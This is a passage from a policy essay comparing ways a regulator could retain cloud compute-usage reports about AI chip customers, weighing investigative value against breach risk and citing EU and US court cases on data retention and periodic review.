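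| Design | What an investigator could establish in 2032 | Who could lose the data in a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps the full report | Who owned and paid for the account, when it used the chips and for how many hours | The provider until it deletes its records, and the agency |
| The agency keeps only its finding | That the agency checked this customer and found no violation | The provider until it deletes its records; the agency has little to lose |
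| The provider keeps the record | Everything the provider still has, which after a four-year period may be nothing | Only the provider, unless the agency requests a copy |

Keeping the full report is best for the investigation, because officials can compare it with reports from other providers, but it is also the riskiest design. If the provider, the regulator and a partner agency each have an independent 5% chance of a breach every year, the chance that someone steals at least one copy within a year is about 14%. A theft from the regulator would also expose customers of every provider at once. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that attackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and warned that almost anyone it had checked since 2000 was likely to be affected.

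In every design, the customers and the people named in the records suffer most of the harm, and having several copies can make it hard to prove who caused a leak. In *Kočner v Europol* (C-755/21 P), Slovak police had given Europol two phones belonging to Marian Kočner, and private messages from them later appeared in the press. In March 2024, the EU Court held Europol and Slovakia jointly liable and awarded Kočner €2,000, without requiring him to prove which of them had leaked the messages.

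A finding alone is the safest thing for the agency to keep, but a later investigator cannot check it. "Below the threshold" was correct for this customer in 2027, but it omits the figure that would matter in 2032. A more useful finding would include the company's registration number, the dates, the chip-hours for each type of chip, and the reasons for the decision. Investigators could then add up the parts of a split run. They would still have trouble connecting companies with different apparent owners, because they would not have the payment details.

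Leaving the record with the provider works well for recent cases. It also keeps the data outside US records law, since information that an agency has not obtained is normally not a federal record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about freedom of information requests for a private research group's data. But the agency has to know which provider to ask, and the provider may have gone out of business or deleted the record. A request also reveals the agency's suspicion to the provider, which might warn its customer.

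A combination is probably best. The agency could keep the full report for perhaps six months while it decides whether the case needs further work, and then reduce it to the more detailed finding. It would keep the full report longer only if it had a specific reason, much as the EU Court required for airline passenger data. The provider would keep the underlying records for their normal period.

### The case for long files

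Agencies have good reasons to keep some files for many years. A pattern may become visible only over time, for example if the same person owns a series of companies that each rent chips for a few months and then close. Officials also change jobs, and a successor may not understand an old decision without the evidence behind it. A fined company may also appeal, and the agency then needs its evidence until the last court has ruled.

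Not all of these reasons require keeping the full report. Officials looking for a pattern need company numbers, owners, dates and totals, but hardly ever a list of when employees logged in. A well-written finding solves much of the problem of staff turnover. An appeal does require the evidence, but only for the disputed case and only until it ends. The Europol proposal already makes an exception for data needed as proof or for legal claims.

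A review date can deal with what remains. The responsible official would have to write down why the agency still needs a file, or the file would be deleted. EU law sometimes requires such reviews. In January 2024 the EU Court ruled against a Bulgarian law under which the police kept the fingerprints and DNA of people convicted of intentional crimes until they died, without periodically reviewing whether this was still necessary (C-118/22).

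Reviews can become a formality if officials copy the same sentence into every file. Europol already had its three-year review rule when the EDPS found the unsorted data, so the rule did not prevent the build-up. An independent supervisor should read a sample of the reasons officials give for keeping records. Reviewing compute reports would be manageable. If an agency held 10,000 of them and spent 20 minutes on each every three years, the reviews would take about 1,100 hours a year, less than one full-time job.
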